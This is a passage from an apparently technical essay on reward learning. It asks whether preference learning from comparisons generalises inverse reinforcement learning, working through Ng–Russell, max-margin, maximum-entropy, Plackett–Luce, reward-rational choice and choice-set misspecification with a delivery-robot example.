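A reward of zero in both places satisfies this, and so does any other constant reward, because every policy is optimal when the robot's actions don't affect its reward. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. To deal with it, they choose, from the rewards that fit, one that clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. For each state, the learner measures how much better the expert's action is than the next best one. It maximises the sum of these gaps minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and keeps every reward between −R_max and R_max.

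With R_max = 1, the learner in the corridor maximises

2(R(door) − R(hall)) − λ(|R(door)| + |R(hall)|).

For λ below 2, the solution is 1 at the door and −1 in the hall. For λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the solution is zero again. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker prove that every problem has such a threshold, and they recommend a λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour.

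The test used a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The learner received the optimal action in all 256 states, which amounts to 1,024 comparisons. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, whereas a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy for the inferred reward matched the expert's in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the expert's action optimal everywhere, the other 6% are presumably states where another action is equally good under the inferred reward.

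Contradictory behaviour would make the problem unsolvable if the comparisons were strict, but these inequalities allow equality, so a solution still exists. For example, an expert who goes from the door to the hall to fetch a parcel and then carries it back implies both R(hall) ≥ R(door) and R(door) ≥ R(hall). Only constant rewards satisfy both, and the penalty selects a reward of zero. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker address this by splitting the demonstration where the expert's goal changes and inferring a separate reward for each part.

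### Comparisons with sampled policies

Usually the learner sees only some of the expert's trajectories, and there may be too many states to list. For this case, Ng and Russell assume a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s). Let φ(π) be the discounted sum of features that policy π collects on average. The policy's average return is then

J(π) = w·φ(π),

so a policy has features and a score, just as a route does. The learner estimates φ(π_E) from the demonstrations and φ(π) for any other policy by running it many times. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the algorithm is a loop:

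1. Start with a random policy π₁.
2. Find the weights under which the expert's policy beats the policies found so far by as much as possible.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a large number of rounds.

In step 2, the learner maximises the sum of p(J(π_E) − J(πᵢ)) over the policies π₁, …, π_k on the list, with every weight between −1 and 1. The function p(x) equals x if x is positive and 2x if it is negative, so a policy that wrongly beats the expert's counts double. Four lines turn this objective into a loss on comparisons:

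Σᵢ p(J(π_E) − J(πᵢ))

= Σᵢ p(w·φ(π_E) − w·φ(πᵢ)), because the reward is linear;

= Σᵢ p(w·zᵢ), where zᵢ = φ(π_E) − φ(πᵢ);

= −Σᵢ c(w·zᵢ), where c(x) = −p(x).

Maximising the first line therefore means minimising the sum of c(w·zᵢ). Here zᵢ is the difference vector of a comparison, w·zᵢ is the gap in score between its two items, and c is the loss with the double penalty that Wirth and colleagues list for explicit preferences between trajectories and trace to Ng and Russell. The data set is

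π_E ≻ π₁, …, π_E ≻ π_k.

Suppose the robot's owner demonstrates route A, and the learner's first policy takes route D. The only comparison is A ≻ D, with difference vector (−1, −2), and the best weights are (−1, −1). Under these weights parcels are bad, so the best route is C, which delivers nothing. Adding A ≻ C changes the objective to

p(−w₁ − 2w₂) + p(w₁).

The best value of w₂ is still −1. The objective then equals 2 for every w₁ between 0 and 1, and 2 + w₁ for negative w₁. Any positive w₁ in this range makes A the best route, so the next policy the learner finds is the demonstration itself. If wrong gaps did not count double, the objective would equal 2 for negative w₁ as well, and the learner could choose weights that rank C above A.

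The owner did not compare any routes herself. The learner generated both alternatives by finding the best route under its current guess of the reward function, and it assumed that she would reject them. A lecture from Brown University (2024) justifies using a penalty instead of strict constraints on the grounds that the expert's policy may not be optimal under any weights. It also describes the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

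### Apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume an expert who maximises a linear reward. According to McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences*, their algorithm keeps the loop but looks for the reward under which the teacher outperforms all earlier policies by the widest margin. In symbols, the learner maximises t subject to

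w·(φ(π_E) − φ(πᵢ)) ≥ t for every i, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

If t can be positive, this is the large-margin rule of Herbrich and colleagues applied to the comparisons π_E ≻ πᵢ. For A ≻ D and A ≻ C, it gives weights in the direction (1, −1). Route A then scores 1 and the other three routes score 0.

The owner's true weights are (3, −2), but Abbeel and Ng mainly want a good policy, and for that the error is harmless. If a policy's average features differ from the expert's by at most ε, its return differs from hers by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less. For longer vectors the limit is proportional to their length, so for (3, −2) it is about 3.6ε. The learner can therefore match her performance without knowing what she wants. McGill University describes an experiment in which a program learned to park from demonstrations and then planned its own path through a new car park. Its driving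 was tidy, sloppy or tolerant of reversing, depending on the demonstrator's style.

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, compares the demonstration with every other policy and demands a larger gap from policies that differ more from it:

w·φ(π_E) ≥ w·φ(π) + ℓ(π) − ξ for every policy π.

The designer chooses ℓ(π), which measures how much π differs from the demonstration and is zero for the demonstration itself. The learner keeps both w and the slack ξ small. For given weights, the smallest possible slack is

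max_π [ℓ(π) − w·(φ(π_E) − φ(π))],

which is the hinge loss on whichever comparison π_E ≻ π the weights violate most. A ranking SVM gives every comparison its own slack, while here all the comparisons from one demonstration share one. The learner never has to list them, because a planner can find the worst violation by maximising w·φ(π) + ℓ(π). For the robot, with ℓ = 1 for routes B, C and D and a high price on slack, the solution is again (1, −1).

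The 2021 survey *Inverse Optimization* classifies all three methods as max-margin. As losses on comparisons, they differ in which rivals they include and in how they penalise a gap that is too small or has the wrong sign.

### What one demonstration implies

Wirth and colleagues state the link in general terms: one can assume that the expert prefers the demonstrated trajectories to all others. Let T be the set of trajectories that the demonstrator could have produced from the same starting state, and τ_E the one she did produce. If her actions have certain outcomes, the implied comparisons are

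τ_E ≽ τ for every τ in T.

A reward function fits the implied comparisons if and only if G(τ_E) ≥ G(τ) for every τ in T, which is the definition of τ_E being an optimal trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from these comparisons therefore have the same feasible reward set. If chance affects the outcomes, the inequalities have to compare the average returns of policies, as in Ng and Russell's version.

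Strict preferences would exclude the zero reward, but they can contradict each other when demonstrations differ. An owner who drives route A on Monday and route D on Tuesday would strictly prefer each to the other, which no reward can fit. With weak preferences, the two routes must have equal rewards. If w₂ = −1, their rewards w₁ and 2w₁ − 2 are equal only at w₁ = 2, so the learner would conclude that a parcel is worth exactly two metres of clean carpet to her.

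Wirth and colleagues point out that algorithms for learning rewards from comparisons can also solve inverse reinforcement learning problems, and that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms work on explicit preferences after small changes. The loss with the double penalty was adapted in this way in 2016. But the data differ, because in inverse reinforcement learning the learner cannot ask for an opinion on a new trajectory. Wirth and colleagues conclude that it therefore cannot improve on the expert's demonstrations.

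For the robot, a demonstration of route A implies A ≻ B, A ≻ C and A ≻ D. With w₂ = −1, A ≻ B always holds, and the other two require 0 < w₁ < 2. The demonstration also makes the assumption about w₂ unnecessary, since A ≻ B already implies that driving on carpet is bad. Together, the three comparisons narrow the direction of w to a cone about 63 degrees wide.

Within that range, the order is A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C if w₁ is above 1 and A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D if it is below 1, so the routes below A are reversed. The robot behaves the same way in both cases as long as route A is open. If someone blocks it, the robot will either deliver two parcels across the carpet or deliver nothing, depending on which value of w₁ the learner happened to choose.

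The comparison D ≻ B settles the matter by narrowing the range to 1 < w₁ < 2. The owner cannot supply this comparison by demonstrating the best route, however often she repeats it, because she prefers A to both B and D. She would have to say whether she prefers B or D, or demonstrate again with route A closed.

### Choosing one option from many

The exact reduction assumes a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. To allow for mistakes, the learner needs the probability of choosing one option from a whole set. The argument that led to the Bradley–Terry model extends to this case. Each option's score again receives an independent Gumbel error. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general result. Option x wins if every rival's error is small enough, and averaging over x's own error, with the same substitution as before, gives

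P(x | C) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z Σ exp(r(y) − r(x))) dz = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)),

where C is the choice set and both sums run over every y in C, including x. This is the Plackett–Luce model. For a ranking, the person chooses a favourite, removes it, chooses again from the rest, and so on, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

With the true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 for routes A, D, B and C, the owner chooses A with probability 0.644, D with 0.237, B with 0.087 and C with 0.032. The probability that she ranks all four correctly is 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313. If the choice set contains only x and y, the formula becomes

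exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula from another direction in 2008. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the learned behaviour to match the demonstrator's average features, but many probability distributions over trajectories do that. They choose the one with the highest entropy,

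−Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

which is the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the requirement. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the reason for this choice: the distribution makes no assumptions beyond those needed to match the features.

To find it, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier η for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and a multiplier for each feature, collected in a vector w. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

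−log P(τ) − 1 − η + w·φ(τ) = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Σ exp(w·φ(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′. The multipliers act as reward weights, since w·φ(τ) is the return G(τ). When transitions are deterministic, the demonstrator can select any trajectory by selecting its actions. The formula is then a Plackett–Luce choice from the set of all trajectories. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao make this connection explicit, and they use their methods for comparisons to prove the first bound on how much data maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs.

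Fitting w by maximum likelihood makes the model's average features equal to the demonstrator's. Suppose the owner makes many drives and takes each route as often as Plackett–Luce predicts. Her drives average 1.20 parcels and 0.56 metres of carpet, and only the weights (3, −2) reproduce both averages. The learner can now tell that she prefers D to B, because she takes D by mistake more often than B. This information comes entirely from her mistakes, so it is only as reliable as the model of those mistakes. If she always takes route A, the fit has no finite solution, as with perfectly consistent comparisons.

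The difficulty in practice is the sum over all trajectories. With four actions at each step, there are over a trillion action sequences of 20 steps. If γ = 1 and all trajectories have the same fixed length, one can avoid listing them by working backwards from the end, where V_soft = 0:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + V_soft(s′),

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a)).

At every step, the model chooses action a with probability exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, every V_soft except the first cancels, and the result is

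exp(G(τ) − V_soft(s₀)).

This is the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole trajectory, and exp(V_soft(s₀)) is the sum that was too long to compute. For larger problems, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes guided cost learning, which trains a policy to produce trajectories roughly as often as the model predicts. The demonstrations are then compared again with trajectories that the program has generated.

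When transitions are random, Q_soft contains the average of V_soft over possible next states, so the terms no longer cancel. The probability of a trajectory then depends partly on chance, so one cannot treat the trajectory as a single choice by the demonstrator. Each action is still a Plackett–Luce choice, but its score is Q_soft, which covers the future as well as the immediate reward.

Kang proves that this version is the same model as dynamic discrete choice, which economists developed separately. Economists assume that a person acts optimally but has private reasons that add a Gumbel-distributed bonus to each action, whereas the maximum-entropy account assumes that she values randomness itself. Both predict the same behaviour, so observing her cannot show which is right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and describe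 what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and its recommended routes improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality.

### Splitting a choice into pairs

In the error-free case, choosing A from four routes is equivalent to three comparisons. In the probabilistic case, the likelihoods differ. The owner chooses A from the full set with probability 0.644, but the product of the three Bradley–Terry probabilities is

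0.881 × 0.953 × 0.731 = 0.613.

This is because each separate comparison involves a new impression of A. In a single choice, the same impression of A is compared with all three rivals, so if it is favourable enough to beat one of them, it will probably beat the others too. If eᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ) − r(x)) for each rival yᵢ, the probability of choosing x in a single choice is 1 / (1 + e₁ + e₂ + …). The product of the pairwise probabilities is 1 / ((1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…), which is always smaller when there are at least two rivals, because expanding its denominator gives the same terms plus some additional positive ones.

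A learner that splits each choice into pairs therefore uses the wrong likelihood, but with enough data it still finds the right reward. Suppose the owner chooses repeatedly from the same set, taking option i nᵢ times and option j nⱼ times. Each choice of i yields a comparison i ≻ j, and each choice of j yields j ≻ i. The terms of the log-likelihood that concern this pair are

nᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + nⱼ log σ(rⱼ − rᵢ),

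and they are largest when σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = nᵢ / (nᵢ + nⱼ). Under Plackett–Luce, the share of i among all choices of i or j approaches

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)),

because the common denominator cancels. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Out of 1,000 drives, for example, the owner takes A about 644 times and D about 237 times, and 644/881 is 0.731, the probability of A ≻ D in a direct comparison. The true rewards give the best fit for every pair at once, so they also give the best fit for the sum.

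This argument holds only if the Plackett–Luce model is correct and the choice set is known. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved convergence for complete rankings, which contain a comparison for every pair, whereas a single choice contains only the comparisons that involve the winner. Splitting a choice into pairs also reduces precision. The three comparisons from one drive depend on the same impression of A, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty in the learned reward.

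### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues describe comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of human feedback as choices that approximately maximise reward. Their formalism has two main ingredients. The choice set C contains the options from which the person chose, whether the learner showed them to her or only assumes them. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory, or a probability distribution over trajectories, so that the reward function can score it. The probability of choosing option c is

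P(c | C) = exp(β E[G(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[G(ψ(c′))]),

where the sum runs over every c′ in C, and β describes how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 1, this is Plackett–Luce with the average return as the score, and the owner chooses route A 64% of the time. At β = 0.5 she chooses it 46% of the time, and at β = 2, 86% of the time. As β grows without limit, only the best options keep a noticeable probability, and the formula turns into the constraints of the error-free case.

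Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a maximum-entropy argument. They consider a person who is satisfied if the average reward of her choices is within some distance of the best reward, and whose choices are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. The greater the distance she tolerates, the smaller β is.

| | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | {τ₁, τ₂}, shown to the person | All trajectories, assumed by the learner |
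| Grounding | ψ(τ) = τ | ψ(τ) = τ |
| Constraint without errors | G(τ₁) ≥ G(τ₂) | G(τ_E) ≥ G(τ) for every τ |
| Probability with errors | exp(βG(τ₁)) / (exp(βG(τ₁)) + exp(βG(τ₂))) | exp(βG(τ_E)) / Σ exp(βG(τ)) |

The two columns differ only in the choice set. If the person makes no errors, a demonstration is equivalent to a collection of comparisons. If the person can make errors, demonstrations and comparisons are both special cases of choice from a set, and the comparison has the smaller set. In Jeon and colleagues' example of a room with a rug, the comparison gave no information about the goal, but a demonstration shows that reaching the goal is good because its choice set includes trajectories that miss it.

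The grounding function matters when the person's choice is not itself a trajectory. As the robot approaches the carpet, its owner can press the off button or do nothing. Pressing the button corresponds to the trajectory in which the robot stops there, and doing nothing corresponds to the route it was about to complete. If she presses it, her action is therefore a comparison between these two trajectories, although nobody asked her to compare them. An instruction such as "stay off the carpet" corresponds to an equal chance of each trajectory that obeys it, here routes A and C. Its score is the average of their returns, 1.5 under the true weights.

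Jeon and colleagues see an advantage and a risk in implicit choice sets. A person can choose from far more trajectories than anyone could show her, but the learner may be wrong about which ones she considered. Suppose a parcel is worth five metres of clean carpet to the owner, and she drives route A because she does not know that the robot can carry two parcels. A learner that includes route D in her choice set will infer that a parcel is worth less than two metres.

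## The claim of generalisation, premise by premise

The statement that preference learning generalises inverse reinforcement learning can mean three things:

- **Rewriting:** one can turn any set of demonstrations into a set of comparisons that the same reward functions fit.
- **Expressiveness:** comparisons can express things that demonstrations cannot, such as which of two poor options is less bad.
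- **Common form:** comparisons and demonstrations are both choices from a set of options.

One problem normally counts as a generalisation of another if it includes every case of the other and more. Preference learning generalises inverse reinforcement learning in this sense only if rewriting and expressiveness both hold. Common form is a looser relationship, in which both problems are cases of a third and neither has to contain the other.

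Expressiveness is the easiest premise to test. If an owner always drives route A, her choices don't show whether she prefers B or C, but she can tell us by answering one question. Her demonstrations can show it only if she makes mistakes in a known pattern or drives again with the better routes closed. The claim therefore holds when the demonstrator makes no errors and the environment does not change.

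*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a method that uses this difference. A robot can use statistical patterns in the teaching data to detect which features the teacher has left underspecified, and then direct the teacher's attention to those features when it asks for preferences. For example, if every demonstration took place in a house without carpets, the delivery robot would ask its owner to compare A with B.

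Demonstrations have an advantage over comparisons because they can introduce new options. A comparison ranks only the options supplied. If nobody has suggested route A, comparing routes B, C and D will not reveal it, but a demonstrator can still drive it.

### The argument for rewriting

The case for rewriting rests on four premises:

1. The demonstrator had a definite choice set.
2. She chose its best member, or a good member with a known pattern of errors.
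3. The options were trajectories.
4. The reward that guided her demonstration would also guide her judgement if someone asked her to compare trajectories.

If premises 1 to 3 hold and the demonstrator made no errors, the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every alternative, which gives one comparison per alternative. Premise 4 matters when a learner combines these implied comparisons with answers to real questions, or when we claim that the demonstrator would have made the same comparisons if asked.

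### Which options did she have?

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Limited skill can have the same effect. Suppose the owner can't steer the delivery robot around the carpet and doesn't know that it can carry two parcels. Her only options are B, which delivers one parcel across the carpet, and C, which delivers nothing. She chooses B. If the robot assumes that she chose between A and B, it infers that she likes having her carpet driven on, when in fact she dislikes it.

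Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from assuming the wrong choice set in four simulated 20 × 20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her choice set. The robot inferred a reward from this path twice, once using her actual choice set and once using a wrong one. The loss is how much worse the robot performed with the wrong set. The table gives the average loss over 24 trials for each kind of error.

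| Robot's assumed set, compared with hers | Is the best option in her set? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes, as B was in the set {A, B}. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order.

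Most of these choice sets were random, so the averages do not show how harmful real misunderstandings are. In one more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's model of her choices also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This mismatch led to a loss of 0.67 points.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. This is a sensible general policy, but it does not help the delivery robot. If the robot assumes that its owner chose B from all four routes, B must score at least as high as A, C and D. The only non-zero linear rewards that satisfy this penalise parcels and reward driving on the carpet, so the robot now has both signs wrong.

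Rewriting demonstrations as comparisons can be defended on the grounds that inverse reinforcement learning also has to assume a choice set. Calling a demonstration optimal means that it is the best of some set, and Ng and Russell's constraints already compare the expert's policy with every alternative. A wrong choice set leads to the same wrong reward whether or not anyone writes out the comparisons. The objection does show that implied comparisons deserve less trust than explicit ones, where the person has at least seen both options.

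### Too many comparisons to list

Even a correct choice set grows exponentially with the number of steps, so algorithms never write out the full list of comparisons. This computational limit doesn't change the equivalence between a demonstration and its full list of comparisons. However, a reward that fits a sample of the comparisons may not fit the rest.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the full set by ranking each demonstration above the trajectories that the learning program has produced itself. The probability of a demonstration τ is then

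exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))),

where R is the reward of a whole trajectory, β describes how reliable the feedback is, and the sum runs over the trajectories ranked below τ. If the owner demonstrates A and the robot has so far tried D and C, the true rewards 3, 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.71 at β = 1. The learner minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If this sum is below log 2, every recorded ranking must be satisfied, because a single pair in the wrong order would have a probability of at most ½ and would contribute at least log 2 on its own.

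The method replaces an assumed choice set with a real list, but it now assumes that demonstrations are better than everything the program does, including what it does later in training. Suppose the owner demonstrates B and the robot then discovers A. The learner records B ≻ A and again infers that the carpet is meant to be driven on. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem with failed demonstrations, which they normally rank below the program's own trajectories. In one test environment the program could easily do as badly as the failed demonstrations, so they dropped that ranking.

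### Was the demonstration the best option?

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that even a perfect demonstration implies only weak preferences, because several actions may be equally good and the demonstrator can show only one of them.

Most demonstrators are not perfect. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, handle this without a model of how errors arise. They assume that someone can state, for each demonstrator k, the largest amount εₖ by which her policy πₖ falls short of the best possible return. A reward function is feasible if

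J(πₖ) ≥ J(π) − εₖ for every policy π and every demonstrator k.

With εₖ = 0, these are the usual implied comparisons. The delivery robot example shows how the extra number can help. Let w₂ = −1, so that w₁ is the value of a parcel in metres of clean carpet, and let its true value be 1.5. One demonstrator always drives D, which is 0.5 worse than A, and another always drives B, which is 1 worse than A. If the learner knows these two figures, the first demonstrator's behaviour implies w₁ ≥ 1.5 and the second's implies w₁ ≤ 2. Route A is optimal for every value in this range, although neither demonstrator drove it. If the learner had treated both demonstrators as optimal, it would have reached a contradiction. If it had known only that D is better than B, it could not have determined whether A is better than D.

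Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can come close to the set for a perfect demonstrator if some mixture of the demonstrators' policies is nearly optimal, or if the demonstrators are all poor but so varied that every seriously misleading reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. These cases show that the older methods can fail, but not how often.

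The method depends on knowing the bounds, because a stated εₖ that is too small can exclude the true reward. The inequalities also contain more information than ordinary preferences, since they limit how much worse one policy may be than another as well as showing which is better.

A demonstrator may also still be learning her own preferences, like someone who tries several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers. Reading each early choice as a preference for that genre over all the others would be a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner.

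A no-regret learner's average loss per step, compared with the best fixed choice, shrinks to zero. An observer can learn her best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. When each step is a separate choice, the observer's total loss over T steps is at most one more than the limit on the learner's total loss. No method can guarantee learning more than her best action, because for every method there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's error in estimating the rewards grows in proportion to T. For example, an owner who drives A from the start has no regret and reveals nothing about B, C and D.

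The other learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × her current estimate of its reward), and her estimates converge to the truth, so her mistakes continue in a predictable pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover all the rewards from how often she takes each action, if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards. An observer who doesn't know how a learner makes mistakes may be able to infer only how other actions compare with her final choice, even from a long record of her progress.

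### Trajectories, policies or actions

Chance creates a problem for premise 3. Suppose the owner sends the robot upstairs by lift. The ride usually takes one minute, but one time in ten the lift sticks and the ride takes 20, so the average is 2.9 minutes. The stairs always take four. The lift is the better choice, but if it sticks during the demonstration, comparing the trajectories would imply that she prefers a 20-minute ride to a four-minute climb.

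The solution is to compare policies. Kim and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the share of discounted time it spends taking action a in state s. The average return is proportional to the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all states and actions, so the implied comparisons become

Σ r(s, a) (d_E(s, a) − d(s, a)) ≥ 0 for every possible d,

where d_E belongs to the expert. These are still half-spaces, but the learner now has to estimate d_E, and one unlucky ride gives a poor estimate.

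Cutting demonstrations into clips causes a different problem, because a clip of optimal behaviour can have a lower return than a clip of worse behaviour. Suppose the robot loses one point for each metre it drives and half a point for each step it waits, and earns ten points for delivering a parcel five metres away. The owner drives it straight to the door. The first two metres of her drive have a return of −2, while waiting for two steps has a return of −1. A learner that compares clips by return would rank waiting higher, although her drive is optimal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* notes that the assumption of optimal demonstrations fits the regret model more cleanly, because no clip has less regret than an optimal one. A learner that uses returns has to compare complete trajectories from the same starting state.

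Many methods, including the Bayesian ones, do not score trajectories at all. They assume that the demonstrator chooses an action in each state with a probability that depends on its optimal action value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)).

Choosing one action at a time by Q* can give different probabilities from choosing a whole trajectory by its return, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the robot can reach the door by one route through the corridor or two routes through the hall, all with the same return. If the owner chooses among trajectories, each has a probability of one third, so she goes through the hall two thirds of the time. If she chooses one action at a time by Q*, the corridor and the hall have equal values, so she takes each half the time.

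Demonstrations can still be rewritten as comparisons, despite this objection, if the compared items are actions, a variant that Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote. Each demonstrated action is then preferred to the other actions in its state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. A demonstration of 20 steps with four available actions each implies 60 comparisons between actions, compared with more than a trillion between trajectories. The drawback is that the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, Q*, depends on the reward through a planning problem, which the learner has to solve again whenever it changes the reward.

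These comparisons concern long-term value. A learner that treats them as comparisons of immediate reward can end up pursuing things the person wanted only as means to something else, and explicit comparisons carry the same risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars partly by how well each will age.

### Showing and judging

Premise 4 is partly empirical, and two driving-simulator studies cast doubt on it. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) found that people wanted an autonomous car to drive more defensively than they did. More than 80% preferred the style they thought was their own, but many were wrong about which style that was. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that only some drivers preferred a style like their own, while most preferred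 a passive style that adapted to the traffic.

One can defend a single reward by arguing that driving and being driven are different situations, so the state should record who is driving. But then a person's driving demonstrates only what she wants when she is in control, and the car needs her preferences as a passenger. The 2018 study's finding about mistaken self-recognition suggests that people may instead have one standard and fail to drive by it. In that case, premise 2 is false and premise 4 may be true. Either way, the car should not learn how to treat its passengers from their driving alone.

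Judging has errors of its own. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a person prefers one option as

η + β × (true difference in reward),

where β is the attention that this particular pair receives and η is a bias, for example towards confident or familiar-looking answers. A pair of options can split people evenly because the options are equally good or because the difference is hard to see, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

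Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than D, and D is better than C. People choose A over D 60% of the time and D over C 90% of the time, but they choose A over C only 60% of the time because A's advantages over C are hard to notice. The majority is right about every pair, but if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks D first, because D's expected wins add up to 1.3 and A's to 1.2. Xing constructs a case like this and proves that no method can generally separate reward, attention and bias from comparisons alone. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models, he finds more cyclic preference than chance would explain. In a separate data set of perceptual judgements, some people's choices responded six times as strongly to a real difference as others' did.

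A demonstrator may err through clumsiness and a judge through inattention, so there is no reason to expect their errors to follow the same pattern. Brown and colleagues allow a different β for each type and source of feedback, which helps if the clumsiness or inattention stays roughly constant within each data set, but cannot correct for attention that varies from pair to pair.

### The opposite classification

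Rothkopf and his co-author Christos Dimitrakakis present inverse reinforcement learning as a form of preference elicitation. The learner knows how the environment works and begins with two priors, one over reward functions and one over the policies that someone with a given reward function might follow. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∫ π(a₁ | s₁) π(a₂ | s₂) … π(a_T | s_T) dP(π | R).

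The integral averages over the possible policies. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same for every reward function. In the version they tested, the policy is the softmax of Q* given above, so the reward function and β determine it completely. The learner approximates the result by sampling:

1. Draw a candidate reward function and a candidate β from their priors.
2. Calculate Q* and the resulting policy.
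3. Calculate the probability of the demonstrated actions under this policy.
4. Accept the candidate if this probability is higher than the current one's. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and keep the current one if it fails.
5. Repeat about 10,000 times, discarding the early samples.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on randomly generated decision processes and mazes, with 100 runs for each setting. Judged by the demonstrator's reward function, its policies were consistently better than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average. The simulated demonstrator followed the same softmax model that the learner assumed, so the test shows what the method can achieve when its model of the demonstrator's errors is correct.

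This result contradicts Wirth and colleagues' conclusion that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert because it cannot get feedback on new trajectories. A learner that can tell the expert's aims from her mistakes can pursue those aims without repeating the mistakes. Their conclusion does hold when the expert is already optimal.

In this model, each observation is a choice from all the actions available in a state, rather than a comparison of a pair. The model therefore supports common form more directly than it supports rewriting. It also allows utilities that are not sums of rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention an agent that collects gold coins in a maze, with a utility equal to the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not. But they leave out the selection of questions, which is central to preference elicitation in user modelling.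 *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that economists had long studied the inference of utility from behaviour under the name of utility or preference elicitation.

Other researchers treat learning from comparisons as part of inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) has a section called "Incorporating Comparisons into IRL", which describes pairwise questions as a special case of rankings and of choosing a favourite from many trajectories. A blog post, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, classes two methods, T-REX and D-REX, the same way. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best by a person and fits a reward function to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. D-REX produces the ranking itself by training a program to imitate the demonstrator and adding increasing noise to its actions, assuming that more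 noise means worse behaviour.

The post also explains when D-REX's theory guarantees a policy better than the demonstrations. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ),

where ε_Φ is the largest difference between the average features of the optimal policy and the learned one, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 at a single state adds two points to the required shortfall. Good demonstrations leave less room for improvement, so the condition is hardest to meet when the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

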